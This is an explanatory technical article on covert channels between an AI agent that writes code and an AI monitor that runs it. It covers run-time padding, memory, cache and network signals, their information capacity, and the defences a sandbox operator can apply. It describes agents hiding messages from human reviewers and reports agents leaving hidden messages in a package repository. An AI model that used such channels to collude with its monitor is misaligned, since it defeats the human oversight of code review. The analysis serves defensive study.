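# Timing and resource-contention signals between AI-written code and a monitor that runs it

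## How one AI comes to run another's code, and what a covert channel is

A covert channel carries information between two willing parties through something nobody built for communication. Computer scientists began describing such channels in the early 1970s, when many people's programs shared one large machine and one program could signal to another by slowing the machine down. A covert channel can also arise when one AI system writes code and a second runs it to check it. The system that writes the code has some influence over how long it runs, how much memory it uses and how it competes with other programs for the hardware, and the system that runs it can observe at least part of this.

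Below, the agent is the AI system that writes the code, so it is the possible sender. The monitor is the AI system that runs and judges the code, so it is the possible receiver. "Willing" means only that the behaviour of both serves the transfer, and implies nothing about an inner life in either.

It is now common for one AI system to run code that another wrote. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI built an automated reviewer because AI systems produce more code than people can check and can't be assumed to be correct or trustworthy. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the reviewer can execute code as well as read it, and that it handles more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) a day. OpenHands'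 *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a quality-assurance agent that opens browsers, runs commands and tries out the changed behaviour as a user would, then posts a report with its evidence and a verdict.

### An example review

Suppose a user reports a bug in a company's software library for handling dates. An agent reads the report and writes a patch that changes a dozen lines in one function and adds two tests. A monitor applies the patch in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without affecting anything outside, and runs the library's 200 tests. All of them pass. The run takes forty seconds and peaks at 300 megabytes of memory. The monitor reads the printed results, perhaps writes a test or two of its own, and returns a verdict, either an approval or a list of objections. A human engineer later sees the patch, the test output and the verdict, and probably nothing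 else.

The agent could have written a function that gives the same answers but does needless work, so that the tests take forty-four seconds instead of forty. The engineer would see 200 passes in either case. If the agent and the monitor both treated the extra four seconds as meaning something, such as "approve this" or "a copy of you wrote this", the agent would have sent the monitor a message without the engineer seeing it.

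Two unrelated programs would need to agree in advance on what the four seconds mean, but copies of one model might not, because systems with the same training could reason their way to the same convention. Copies of one model do review each other at OpenAI. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI post, Trębacz (2025) explained that the company's reviewer and code generator are both part of the same Codex model, and that the reviewer covers every internal pull request. According to a summary of the talk, Trębacz also saw models possibly gaming the verification checks, which the summary lists among the new risks.

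None of this shows that a monitor would cooperate. ZenML reports that authors inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which is evidence against the reviewer habitually approving its sibling's work. But that figure comes from everyday use and doesn't show what happens when the code carries a signal. Whether language models can send and read one is an empirical question. There is some reason to take signalling between agents seriously in general. Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), a commentator's account of recent security incidents, reports that from early May onward, agents at OpenAI had used an internal package repository as a message board for hidden messages to one another. Those messages were stored, though, and nothing in the account suggests that timing played a part.

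An agent that writes a patch can hide much more information in its text than in its run time. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) catalogues the ways to hide information in an agent's outgoing messages: invisible characters, runs of spaces, the order of items in structured data, and the choice between synonyms. A company that doesn't filter the text therefore has little reason to worry about timing. Text is easier to clean, however. A filter can strip the comments from a patch and rename its variables before the monitor sees it, but it has to preserve the program's behaviour. This largely preserves the run time too, so timing matters most once the text has been filtered.

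### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data back to the program's owner. He assumed the system already blocked unauthorised access to files, and described other ways the program could leak data. It could put information into the bill for its services, since the owner gets a copy. If the owner paid for the computing, the program could also signal through the amount of time it used. It could hold files open so that another program found them locked. Or it could vary how heavily it loaded the machine, so that a program running alongside noticed the change in speed. Lampson pointed out that this last method is noisy, but that suitable coding gets a message through reliably as long as the program has some effect on the other's speed, though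 the rate may be very low if the effect is small.

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, was a sufficient remedy, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. His alternative was masking, in which the caller decides in advance what the program may contribute to the bill or the system load, and the operating system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk traffic. Because enforcement could take a lot of resources, he suggested a less demanding option for customers who could accept some leakage, which was to bound the channel's capacity (the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably).

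Lampson wanted a program that could transmit nothing to anyone *except its caller*. In the example review, however, the caller is the monitor, which is the suspected receiver, so it can't do the masking. The company operating the sandbox, which controls what passes from the run to the monitor, has to do it instead. The company can't simply cut the connection, because there would be no reason to run the code if the monitor got no information from the run.

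### Storage, timing and side channels

Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel put to another use, and reserved "covert" for paths such as system load. Later writers use the word more widely and divide covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. The standard definitions come from *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a manual for the US government's security evaluations. In a storage channel, one process writes to a location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of a resource to change the response time the receiver observes.

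*Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a paper on an early time-sharing system, describes the classic storage channel, in which one process fills a system-wide table and another checks whether the table is full. The message board in the package repository was a storage channel too. Reviews can create one by accident. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the documentation for the sandbox in which the company's Claude models run code, a developer can reuse a container (the sandboxed environment for a run) across requests. Its files persist between requests, and the container expires 30 days after its creation. If an agent and a monitor shared a container, the agent could leave a note in it. Using a fresh sandbox for every review satisfies Lampson's first rule, that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next.

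The boundary between the two types is not firm. Gligor concedes that no fundamental distinction exists in theory, and in practice separates them by whether the parties rely on a common time reference. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, questioned the division and discussed channels with aspects of both. The 300 megabytes in the example can produce either type of signal. A monitor that reads the peak-memory figure from a report needs no clock, but it does need one if it detects the memory shortage by its own program slowing down.

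A different line separates covert channels from side channels, and it depends on the sender. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, reserve "covert channel", in the narrow sense, for the case where sender and receiver collude. A side channel has an unwitting sender, such as an encryption program whose use of memory betrays its key to a neighbour. The hardware effect can be identical, but a cooperating sender gets far more through it: Ge and colleagues put the rate of a side channel generally orders of magnitude below that of a covert channel using the same mechanism. This affects how far the published evidence carries over. A defence that holds up against an attacker spying on an innocent program may still fail against two programs that cooperate. (Some recent work on AI agents uses the words differently. Metere, for instance, calls any signal in the timing or size of messages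 a side channel, whatever the sender's part in it.)

### Two clocks

Wray's paper also described timing channels in a way that makes them easier to search for. As Li, Gao and Reiter summarise it in *StopWatch*, a receiver measures the timing of events with a clock that is independent of those events, and a clock can be any sequence of events the receiver can observe. The receiver therefore reads a timing channel by comparing two clocks. In the example review, the start and finish of the tests make up one clock, and the time of day would be the natural choice for the other.

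Wray identified four sources of clocks in a conventional computer: a simple loop that counts its own repetitions, the memory system, input and output devices such as disks and networks, and the real-time clock. A company that hides the time of day from the sandbox therefore removes only one of these sources, though the others may be poorer. Li and colleagues note that every documented timing side-channel attack they found relied on a real-time or input/output clock, probably because real time is the most intuitive and dependable reference.

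The two clocks must be independent for the monitor to learn anything from them. If another workload on the same machine slows the tests and the counting loop by the same proportion, the final count doesn't change. A defender can therefore either deprive the monitor of a second clock or tie the two clocks together so that they always agree.

### Where the monitor can read a duration

In the example review, the comparison can happen in the sandbox tool's report, in the monitor's own test code, or in the delay before the tool responds.

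Anthropic's documentation describes one current tool that returns a Bash command's normal output, its error messages, a return code for success or failure, and a list of any files produced for the user. The result has no field for elapsed time or memory. In one mode of use, however, each block of Python has a 90-second limit, and a block that overruns returns a timeout message, so the model learns whether the run exceeded the limit. Anthropic also bills developers by execution time when the tool runs without web search or web fetch. This bill is nearly the same as Lampson's, except that it goes to the developer, and the usage record in the response counts requests rather than seconds.

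The Anthropic documentation doesn't cover other vendors' tools, which may return more fields. It does mention developers who supply their own command-line tool and run it in an environment they control. Those developers choose which fields the tool returns.

The missing field is only a modest obstacle because of the second reading point. The monitor may run commands and write code, so it can read a clock before and after the tests and print the difference. Often it doesn't need to, since many test programs finish by printing how long they took, and that line reaches the monitor as normal output. Editing the tool's report isn't enough to close this reading point; the company has to change what clocks show inside the sandbox.

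The delay before the tool answers lies outside the sandbox. According to Purdue University's lecture notes on Steven Lipner's 1975 comment on the confinement problem, a system could show each user a virtual time that depends only on that user's own activity, but users also have a sense of time from outside the system. A person can look at a wristwatch, but a language model generates nothing while it waits, and the wait leaves no trace in the text it reads next. The monitor can therefore detect the delay only if the surrounding software timestamps messages or the monitor can check another clock before and after the call. Much software does timestamp its messages, so this is worth checking in each system.

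### Program-determined and contention signals

All three readings give a duration, and a duration mixes two things. Roughly,

T ≈ N × c,

where T is the duration, N is the number of instructions the tests execute, and c is the average time per instruction. The code and its input fix N. The value of c depends on the hardware, on how the code uses memory, and on what else is running on the same hardware at that moment.

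A program-determined signal comes from the work the code itself does, and it recurs whenever the same code runs on the same input. An example is the needless work that lengthens the tests from forty seconds to forty-four. The agent chooses the message when it writes the patch and doesn't have to be running when the monitor reads it.

A contention signal arises when one running process slows another through shared hardware or a shared service. *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, by Gray, analyses a standard case in which two processors reach memory over the same bus and heavy traffic from one delays the other's requests. This could happen in the review if the agent were doing its next task on the same physical machine while the monitor ran the tests. The patch would then contain no signal, and the signal would be entirely in c. Lampson's list includes one signal of each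 type. The computing time charged to the owner is program-determined, and the load on the system is a contention signal.

Defences act on different parts of the product. Moving the monitor to a separate machine removes the agent's other activity from c, but the padded function still executes its extra instructions and takes longer. The move also doesn't stop a background process that the patch starts inside the sandbox, which can slow the monitor's tests. Li and colleagues built StopWatch to hide cloud customers' activity from one another. In its basic form, it replaces real time with a virtual time that advances with the instructions a program has executed. A neighbour can't alter that count, so contention no longer affects the clock. But a patch that executes ten percent more instructions shows exactly ten percent more virtual time, without noise. This is harmless for cloud customers, because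 the program is only timing itself, but in the example review it would give the monitor a cleaner reading of a program-determined signal than an ordinary clock does.

To close a program-determined signal, the company must withhold or blur the figure, or make different runs take the same time. Each of these also makes it harder for an honest monitor to detect slow code, which is a real fault. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* includes performance among the issues its reviewer should look for. However, program-determined signals are easier to investigate afterwards. An auditor can run the same patch on the same input a month later and recover the same instruction count, whereas a contention signal is gone once the run ends unless somebody was recording the load on the machine.

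## How run time, memory, processor load, caches and network delay can carry a signal

### Run time

The padded date function in the example review signals through its run time, the simplest of the five carriers. The program itself determines this signal, so the agent and the monitor don't have to share a machine or be active at the same time.

Anything else that affects a duration can hide the signal in it. An operating system gives programs the processor in short turns, and a timer keeps counting while a program waits for its next one. Maurice, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Hello from the Other Side*, measured these waits on an ordinary Intel processor. Their program was off the processor for less than a millisecond in every second when little else was running, and for several hundred milliseconds under heavy load.

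On the quiet machine, waiting would add less than 40 milliseconds to a forty-second test run, so four seconds of padding would stand out. If a busy machine made the program wait for 300 milliseconds of every second, the same forty seconds of work would take about 57, and the padding could easily be mistaken for a change in load between runs. To separate the two, the monitor can use the operating system's count of how long the program held the processor, which excludes waiting. It can also run the tests several times, since the padding stays the same while the waits vary.

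### Memory

Peak memory can carry a signal in much the same way. The agent has the function hold more data at once, and the monitor reads the peak (300 megabytes in the example) from a report. This signal is also program-determined, and the two parties don't need to share hardware. Peak memory is usually steadier than run time, because other programs competing for the machine slow the function down without increasing the memory it needs. It still varies somewhat, mostly because memory the program has finished with isn't always reclaimed at the same point.

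Memory can also carry a contention signal if the agent has a program running on the monitor's machine. That program could use so much of the shared memory that the monitor's tests don't have enough and slow down. It could also compete with the tests for bandwidth between the processors and main memory.

Wu, Xu and Wang (2013), in *Whispers in the Hyper-space*, built a channel of the crowding type between two virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, and a cloud company typically runs several on one physical machine (the host), often for different customers. The sender either disturbed the memory system or left it alone, and the receiver timed its own memory accesses. Neither program needed special privileges. In the laboratory, 50 transmissions of a kilobyte each averaged 747 bits per second, and 0.09% of the data arrived wrong. Each processor in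 the host had its own share of the memory, so there was no single memory bus to crowd. The channel still worked because certain rare memory operations make every processor in the machine wait.

The rate depended heavily on the conditions. A preliminary test with no provision for errors suggested a raw rate of over 38,000 bits per second, which fell to the 747 bits per second once the transmission was made reliable. On Amazon's EC2, a service that rents out virtual machines, Wu and colleagues reached about 300 bits per second with 0.5% error. On EC2's "micro" machines, which Amazon throttles after sustained use, they reached about 108 bits per second with 0.75% error through the throttled periods.

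Heavy memory use by other virtual machines on the same host could stop the channel. When eight others on the laboratory host ran a program that saturates memory, the error rate approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues thought normal applications would rarely load memory so heavily for long, and this seems right for test suites like the one in the example.

### Processor load

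In Lampson's system-load signal, the sender either computes heavily or sits idle, and the receiver times a fixed piece of its own work, which takes longer when the sender is busy. The signal depends on contention, so both must run at the same time on the same machine.

Any other busy program causes the same slowdown, so the receiver learns very little from one slow reading on a host with many users. The sender has to sustain the load long enough, or repeat it often enough, for the receiver to distinguish it from load from other users' programs, which makes the crude form of the channel slow.

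Two programs can run at the same time on one processor core, and their competition for its internal parts can carry a signal. *Remote Scheduler Contention Attacks* (2024) measures a channel through one such part, the scheduler, which queues instructions for execution. The receiver was JavaScript code confined by a web browser's sandbox. The channel carried 892 bits per second with 1.46% error on AMD Zen 3 processors and 941 bits per second with 0.69% error on Zen 4, the next generation. This suggests that a receiver needs no privileged access, which test code in a monitor's sandbox would also lack. The channel also depends on where the programs run. On the Zen 3 machine, 17 of 150 packets were lost because the sender was sharing a core with the wrong thread.

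Programs can also signal through contention on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models. *NVBleed* (2025) describes two programs in one virtual machine that signal by crowding the link between its GPUs. The channel reached 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% error on Google's cloud, and 60.71 kilobits per second with 1.86% error on an Nvidia DGX-1 server. A second design, which didn't use contention in the same way, reached at most 1.39 kilobits per second on the DGX-1. Tests for a date library don't need a GPU, so these figures matter mainly when the code under review trains or runs models.

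A GPU can also leak information when no program is deliberately sending it. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that a program's timings of its own work on a shared GPU were usually enough to identify which of two approval settings a neighbouring AI agent was using. The probing roughly tripled the agent's response time.

### Caches

A processor cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Programs on the same processor share parts of it, so a program that loads a lot of data pushes out other programs' data. The sender signals by either doing this or not. The receiver times a read of its own data, which is quick if the data is still in the cache and slow if it has to come from main memory. The sender and receiver must be on the same host, and usually on the same processor chip. They must also run at the same time or in close alternation, before other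 programs overwrite the cache. This is a contention signal, and its noise comes from the data that other programs load.

Early measurements suggested that cache channels posed little risk in clouds. Percival estimated that two programs sharing a core on a machine without virtualisation could exchange 400 kilobytes per second. Wu and colleagues recount that Ristenpart and colleagues achieved only 0.2 bits per second on EC2 in 2009, well below the one bit per second that the US government's security criteria treated as acceptable. Xu and colleagues then studied how noise affected a cache channel between virtual machines. According to Maurice and colleagues, the rate fell from 215 to 81 bits per second when a third virtual machine joined the host, and the error rate rose from about 5% to 28%.

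Wu and colleagues gave three reasons for this collapse:

- A program in a virtual machine can't easily find out where in the physical cache its data will sit, so it can't aim precisely.
- The hypervisor, the software that shares the host among virtual machines, decides who runs when. Sender and receiver therefore rarely get the neat alternation that the older methods assumed. On EC2, only 10.5% of the receiver's measurements in Xu's study were usable.
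- If the two run on cores that share no cache, they have no channel.

Maurice and colleagues showed that noise doesn't protect cloud customers from covert channels through the cache, contrary to what many people had concluded. They sent nine megabytes of image data between two EC2 virtual machines at 45.25 kilobytes per second (roughly 360,000 bits per second) without an error. They treated the cache like a bad radio link, using programs that detected when one side had missed its turn, resent lost data and corrected the remaining errors. With web servers and artificial load running on the virtual machines, the rate stayed between about 34 and 45 kilobytes per second, still without errors. The channel was reliable enough to carry a remote login session, which ends as soon as one packet arrives corrupted.

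Maurice and colleagues had favourable conditions, since they rented a whole host and put their own virtual machines on it. The heaviest load they tried also stopped the two programs from establishing contact, although it didn't break a transmission already under way. Still, the best published rate on EC2 rose by a factor of more than a million in eight years, and most of the gain came from better methods at both ends. A low measured rate is therefore weak evidence that a channel is safe, because it may only reflect what the first people to try it could achieve.

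Operating systems keep copies of recently read files in memory, in the page cache. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) measures a channel through this cache across containers and virtual machines. The sender either reads a piece of a file or doesn't, and the receiver times its own read of the same piece to tell whether it was already in memory. The error rate was below 0.1% in Docker containers and in one mode of gVisor, which puts an extra layer of software between a container and the host. It stayed below 2% in another gVisor mode that makes the timings more variable. The paper concludes that stronger isolation mainly makes the signal noisier and doesn't remove the shared state that carries it.

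A channel through the page cache has looser conditions than one through a processor cache because the sender and receiver don't have to run at the same time. The cached copy of a file stays in memory after the sender has finished, until the system needs the space. The sender and receiver must share a host and the same underlying file data, which is plausible in code review because a company often starts all its sandboxes from one standard image. A fresh sandbox for every review removes leftover files, but the page cache can belong to the host and outlast the sandbox. An auditor who reruns the patch elsewhere won't find the signal, so it is closer to a contention signal than to one determined by the program.

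Code also affects its own speed through the way it uses the cache. Two versions of a function might execute the same number of instructions, but if one reads its data in order and the other jumps around in memory, the second will be slower when the data is too large for the cache. The slowdown changes c rather than N in the earlier formula, but it comes from the code itself and largely recurs on the same kind of processor. An auditor who compares only instruction counts would miss it.

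### Network delay

A sandbox may have network access so that the code can download packages or call other services. This access allows two kinds of signal. In a contention signal, the sender puts load on a link or service that the receiver also uses. Both must be active at the same time, but they need not be on the same machine. In a program-determined signal, the code under review answers requests slowly. For example, if the patch changes a web service and the monitor tests it from another machine, padding in the code delays the reply.

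The question for slow replies is how small a difference survives the journey. Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, asked this about secrets leaking from honest servers, and described each measurement roughly as

response time = a × processing time + propagation time + jitter.

Here a corrects for clocks that run at slightly different speeds, propagation time is the typical round-trip time, and jitter is the random variation in it. The propagation time cancels out when the receiver compares two replies, so only jitter interferes with the signal, even when the round trip is long.

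In experiments in 2004 and 2005, Crosby and colleagues had a client ask a server to pause for a set time, between 100 nanoseconds and 8 milliseconds, and then reply. With 1,000 measurements, a simulated attacker could reliably detect differences of 200 nanoseconds on a local network and 30 microseconds over the Internet. The jitter was skewed, with most replies taking about the same time and a few arriving very late. This made the average a poor summary, and the researchers got better results from the faster replies.

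Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef (2026), in *Time and Time Again*, repeated the comparison with servers on Google's cloud. Measuring round trips, they needed 32 requests to detect a difference of 500 microseconds with 95% success, 2,944 for 50 microseconds, and 10,337 for 25 microseconds. They couldn't detect anything smaller, even with 100,000 requests.

They then replaced the client's clock with timestamps that the server attaches to its own network packets. These record when the request arrived and when the reply left, so network delay no longer affected the measurement. With timestamps that advanced once a millisecond, 47 requests were enough to detect the 50-microsecond difference. Timestamps that advanced every microsecond revealed a difference of 750 nanoseconds, but this took more than 80,000 requests. A sandbox tool that records its own start and finish times gives the monitor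 the same advantage, even if the monitor runs in another building.

Both studies looked for the smallest detectable difference, because an honest server isn't designed to reveal its secrets. A sender that intends to signal can choose a difference of any size. Four seconds is more than 100,000 times the 30 microseconds that Crosby and colleagues detected over the Internet, so ordinary jitter wouldn't hide it, even in a single measurement.

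Rate limits can cause much larger variations. On a serverless platform, a customer supplies a function and the cloud company decides where to run it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Serverless Cloud Infrastructure for Large-Scale Data Processing* (2025) finds that a function on Amazon's platform could receive data at 1.2 gibibytes per second for about a quarter of a second, then averaged 75 mebibytes per second. At those rates, a 300-mebibyte download takes a quarter of a second if the function still has its full allowance of fast transfer, and four seconds if it has used that allowance up. A download that carries no signal could therefore produce the same difference as the agent's padding.

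Under such limits, a program that uses up the allowance also slows whatever runs next in the same environment. The throttling that Wu and colleagues met on EC2 did this with processor time. In a review, code from the patch could in principle slow the monitor's tests after it had finished running. Neither study tried to send a message this way, so neither measured a rate for it, but a company checking its sandbox for contention should include shared allowances as well as shared hardware.

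### Why these rates don't transfer to a code review

The fastest channels used programs built solely to send and receive over them. Wu and colleagues profiled each system before transmitting, to find what worked best on it. The programs that Maurice and colleagues used on EC2 spent two or three seconds establishing which parts of the cache to use, and the receiver could then request anything it had missed. In the example review, the agent finishes the patch before the monitor runs it, so the agent can't measure how noisy the sandbox will be that day. The monitor can run the same code again but can't request a different transmission.

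The clocks also differ greatly in precision. On one of the laboratory processors that Maurice and colleagues used, a group of reads usually took 120 to 240 processor cycles when the data was in the cache and 380 to 800 when it wasn't. The difference is about a tenth of a microsecond. A test program that prints its duration to the nearest hundredth of a second can't show this difference, because a hundredth of a second is about 100,000 times longer.

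The amount of information a signal carries also depends on how many readings the receiver takes. At 300 bits per second, the memory channel on EC2 would deliver 12,000 bits during a forty-second test run, because the receiver keeps taking new measurements throughout. A monitor that sees only the total duration gets one reading, which will carry a few bits, depending on how many different durations the monitor can tell apart.

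A monitor that is allowed to write and run its own code could take fine measurements inside the sandbox. If the agent also had a program running on the same host, the conditions would be much closer to those of the published experiments. Someone could find the monitor's measuring code among its commands. But if the monitor instead read a message in a printed duration, the record would look the same as if it had ignored the duration.

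Placement is also different. Researchers have to arrange for two virtual machines to share a host, either by searching for a match or by renting the whole machine. In a review system, the company that operates the sandbox decides where everything runs. It may put the agent's work and the monitor's tests on one host simply because that is cheaper, or keep them apart without having thought about covert channels at all. The published rates can't settle which of these applies, so a company has to check the conditions in its own system:

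| Carrier | Must the two share a machine? | Must they run at once? | Type of signal | What the receiver needs | Ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run time | No | No | Program-determined | A reported duration, or a clock in the sandbox | Waiting for the processor; changes in its speed |
| Peak memory | No | No | Program-determined | A reported memory figure; no clock | When the system reclaims unused memory |
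| Memory shortage or traffic | Yes | Yes | Contention | A clock, and memory accesses to time | Neighbours' memory use |
| Processor load | Yes; the same core for the finer form | Yes | Contention | A clock, and a fixed piece of work to time | Any other busy program |
| Processor cache | Yes; usually the same chip | Yes, or in close alternation | Contention | A very fine clock and many readings | Other programs' data; irregular turns |
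| Page cache | Yes, with the same underlying files | No, if the copy is still in memory | Closest to contention | A clock that separates reads from memory and storage | Other programs' file use |
| Network: slow replies | No | No | Program-determined | A clock at either end; many readings for small differences | Network jitter; load on the server |
| Network: crowded link or service | No, but they must share the link or service | Yes | Contention | A clock, and requests to time | Other traffic; rate limits |

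## How much information such a signal can carry

### Counting the possible readings

A monitor that sees only the total duration of a test run gets one number. If that number can take k different values, and the agent can produce any of them, one report can pick out one of k messages. A choice between two messages is one bit, a choice among four is two bits, and in general a report carries at most

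log₂(k) bits.

If the monitor sees only whether a run hit its time limit, the signal has two possible values and carries at most one bit. A duration between 40.00 and 44.00 seconds, printed to the hundredth, has 401 possible values and carries at most about 8.6 bits.

The bound covers everything the monitor receives, so k must count every possible combination of values in the report. If the report also gives peak memory, and the agent can choose among 64 memory figures, there are 401 × 64 combinations and the limit rises by six bits, to about 14.6. If the test program prints a time for each of the library's 200 tests, the report can carry up to 200 bits even if each time can take only two values. A company that counts only the total duration would miss nearly all of this capacity.

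When the program determines the signal, running the same patch again can help the monitor read the same message more accurately, but it doesn't raise the limit on how much information the signal can carry.

The bound holds with or without noise, but it's useful only when k is small. A duration reported to unlimited precision could take infinitely many values. Khanna and Sudan note that the same is true of signal strength in any physical channel, and that noise normally keeps the capacity finite. So unless the clock is very coarse, noise in the run time determines how many durations the monitor can tell apart.

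### Two durations in noise

The simplest noisy case has two levels. Suppose the agent either leaves the date function alone, so the tests take 40 seconds on average, or pads it so they take 40.5. The gap between the levels, d, is 0.5 seconds. Suppose also that the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) and that its spread, σ, is 0.5 seconds, where σ is the standard deviation of the run time across runs of the same code.

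The monitor's best guess is "padded" if the run took more than 40.25 seconds, the midpoint, and "not padded" otherwise. It guesses wrong when noise pushes a run across the midpoint, which is d/2 from either average. The error rate is therefore

p = Q(d / 2σ),

where Q(x) is the chance that a Gaussian quantity lands more than x standard deviations above its average. Here the midpoint is half a standard deviation away, and Q(0.5) is about 0.31. The monitor misreads 31% of runs.

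A reading that is right 69% of the time carries much less than 0.69 of a bit, because a coin toss would be right half the time and carries nothing. Claude Shannon's information theory measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of one of the answers. Entropy is one bit when p is a half and zero when the answer is certain. Before the run, the monitor lacks one bit, namely whether the function is padded. Afterwards it has a guess, but it still doesn't know whether the guess is wrong, and that uncertainty is H(p). The capacity of the two-level channel is the difference:

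C = 1 − H(p).

With p at 0.31, H(p) is about 0.89, so each run carries about 0.11 bit. This understates the leak, because the monitor records only which side of the midpoint each run falls on. A run of 42 seconds is much better evidence of padding than a run of 40.3 seconds. If the monitor keeps the exact durations, the capacity is about 0.16 bit per run.

The information each run carries depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, and the agent chooses the gap. With the four seconds of padding in the original example and the same noise, the midpoint is four standard deviations from either average run time, so the monitor misreads about 3 runs in 100,000 and each run carries almost a full bit.

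At that point the agent gains more from adding durations than from widening the gap between them. It could use three durations, two seconds apart, within a four-second range. The monitor would misread a few percent of runs, and each run would carry roughly log₂(3), or 1.6, bits. If the noise fell to 0.1 seconds, nine durations half a second apart would fit in the same range. The monitor would then misread about 1% of runs, and each run would carry about three bits.

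### Averaging over repeated runs

The monitor can also reduce the noise by averaging several runs of the same code, because the random delays partly cancel. If the delays in n runs are independent, the spread of the average is σ/√n, so the error rate becomes

p = Q(d√n / 2σ).

Averaging sixteen runs cuts the noise in the half-second example from 0.5 seconds to 0.125. The midpoint is then two standard deviations from each mean, and the error rate falls from 31% to about 2.3%.

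The same formula gives the noise needed to hide a signal from a monitor that can repeat its runs. The error rate depends on √n/σ, so keeping it fixed requires noise that grows with the square root of the number of runs. To keep the error at 31%, the noise would have to be 2 seconds instead of 0.5 against sixteen runs, 5 seconds against a hundred, and 50 seconds against ten thousand, which is longer than the tests themselves. If the noise doubles, the monitor needs four times as many runs for the same accuracy. A limit on repeat runs therefore makes any given amount of noise more effective at hiding the signal, whether the noise is natural or a company adds it deliberately.

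Averaging makes the signal more reliable but reduces how much information the runs can carry. The sixteen averaged runs together deliver about 0.84 bit. If each run carried a fresh symbol, sixteen runs could deliver 16 × 0.11, or about 1.7 bits, with suitable coding across them. That would take sixteen patches, or one patch that behaves differently each time. A monitor that reruns a single two-level patch can never get more than one bit from it.

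The rule also depends on the runs being independent, and on a real machine they often aren't. If another customer's job slows the host for an hour, it slows all sixteen runs, and averaging doesn't remove the shared delay. The monitor would have to spread its runs over several machines or several days, or time a known piece of code for comparison.

Real noise is often lopsided too, because waiting for the processor can lengthen a run but can't shorten it. In *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996) studied two-symbol channels in which noise affects only one of the symbols, and described them as the basis for a large class of covert channels. In the review, load could make an unpadded run look padded, but a run that finished in 40 seconds could not have contained the padding, which helps the monitor. If noise makes 31% of unpadded runs look padded and never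 makes a padded run look unpadded, the standard formula for such a channel gives about 0.49 bit per run, more than four times the figure for symmetric noise.

### Millen's channel model

Shannon developed information theory for communication lines. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) showed how to apply it to a computer with several users. Earlier security models could establish whether information flowed from one user to another, but not how much.

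Millen divided the computer's activity into trials, each of which ends when the receiver gets an output. The channel's input, X, is everything the sender did during the trial, and its output, Y, is what the receiver sees. Everything the other users did is noise. The information that passes in one trial is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

which is the uncertainty in the output minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the input. Capacity is the largest value the sender can reach by choosing how often to use each input. In the example review, a trial is one test run, X is the choice of padding and Y is the reported duration.

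He analyzed a machine with a single switch that any user can flip. The receiver sees only whether the switch ends up on or off. Let q be the probability that the other users together flip it an even number of times. The capacity is 1 − H(q) bits per trial, the same formula as for two durations in noise. If the receiver knows how many times the others flipped the switch, it can allow for their flips and get the full bit. If it doesn't know, and odd and even are equally likely, the capacity is zero, even though the sender affects the switch every time.

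A system passes an older test, called non-interference, only if deleting all the sender's actions would leave the receiver's outputs unchanged. Millen called the test pessimistic because it can indicate a possible leak where no information flows. This machine would always fail the test, as any code review would, because the monitor's report is supposed to depend on the patch. The company therefore needs to know the capacity, which measures how much information passes.

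The switch also shows that noise hides the signal only if the receiver can't account for it. A monitor that can see how busy the host was, or read processor time excluding waiting, can subtract much of the apparent noise. Millen warned that capacity figures vary widely with assumptions about other users. A company that measures its sandbox on a busy afternoon and assumes the monitor can't see the load may get a low capacity figure that doesn't hold in general.

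He also distinguished bits per trial from bits per second. At forty seconds a run, 0.11 bits per run is less than 0.003 bits per second. A receiver that rarely checks the signal may get a lot of information per check and still have a rate close to zero, so it is easy to mistake a high figure per check for a high rate. In a later retrospective, *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen joked about the rigour of these estimates, noting that researchers called the rate "bandwidth", which is a property of analogue signals measured in hertz.

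### Randomness in a queue

In Millen's switch, other users' random behaviour could close the channel completely. *Bits through queues* (Anantharam and Verdú, 1996) is the main theoretical evidence that random delays in a busy computer don't do the same to a timing channel. It calculates how much information can pass through a queue by timing alone.

In the model, a sender submits identical packets to a server that handles them one at a time. Because the packets are identical, the sender can communicate only by choosing when to submit each one. The receiver sees when each packet leaves. The server takes a random time to handle each packet, with an average of 1/μ seconds, so it can handle μ packets per second on average. In the main case the service times are exponential, so the time a packet has already spent in service doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

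The capacity is easiest to calculate in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

1. Suppose packets leave at an average rate of λ per second, so the average gap between departures is 1/λ.
2. Of all random times with a given average, exponential ones have the highest entropy, namely 1 + ln(average). The gaps can therefore have an entropy of at most 1 + ln(1/λ).
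3. The service time contributes 1 + ln(1/μ) of that entropy, and this part is noise.
4. Subtracting the noise leaves at most ln(μ/λ) nats per packet, or λ ln(μ/λ) nats per second.

Anantharam and Verdú proved that suitable coding reaches this limit. If the sender submits packets too quickly, they pile up in the queue and their original spacing is lost. If it submits them too slowly, each gap carries more information but there are few gaps. The best rate is λ = μ/e, where e is about 2.718, and the capacity there is

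C = μ/e nats per second, or about 0.53μ bits per second.

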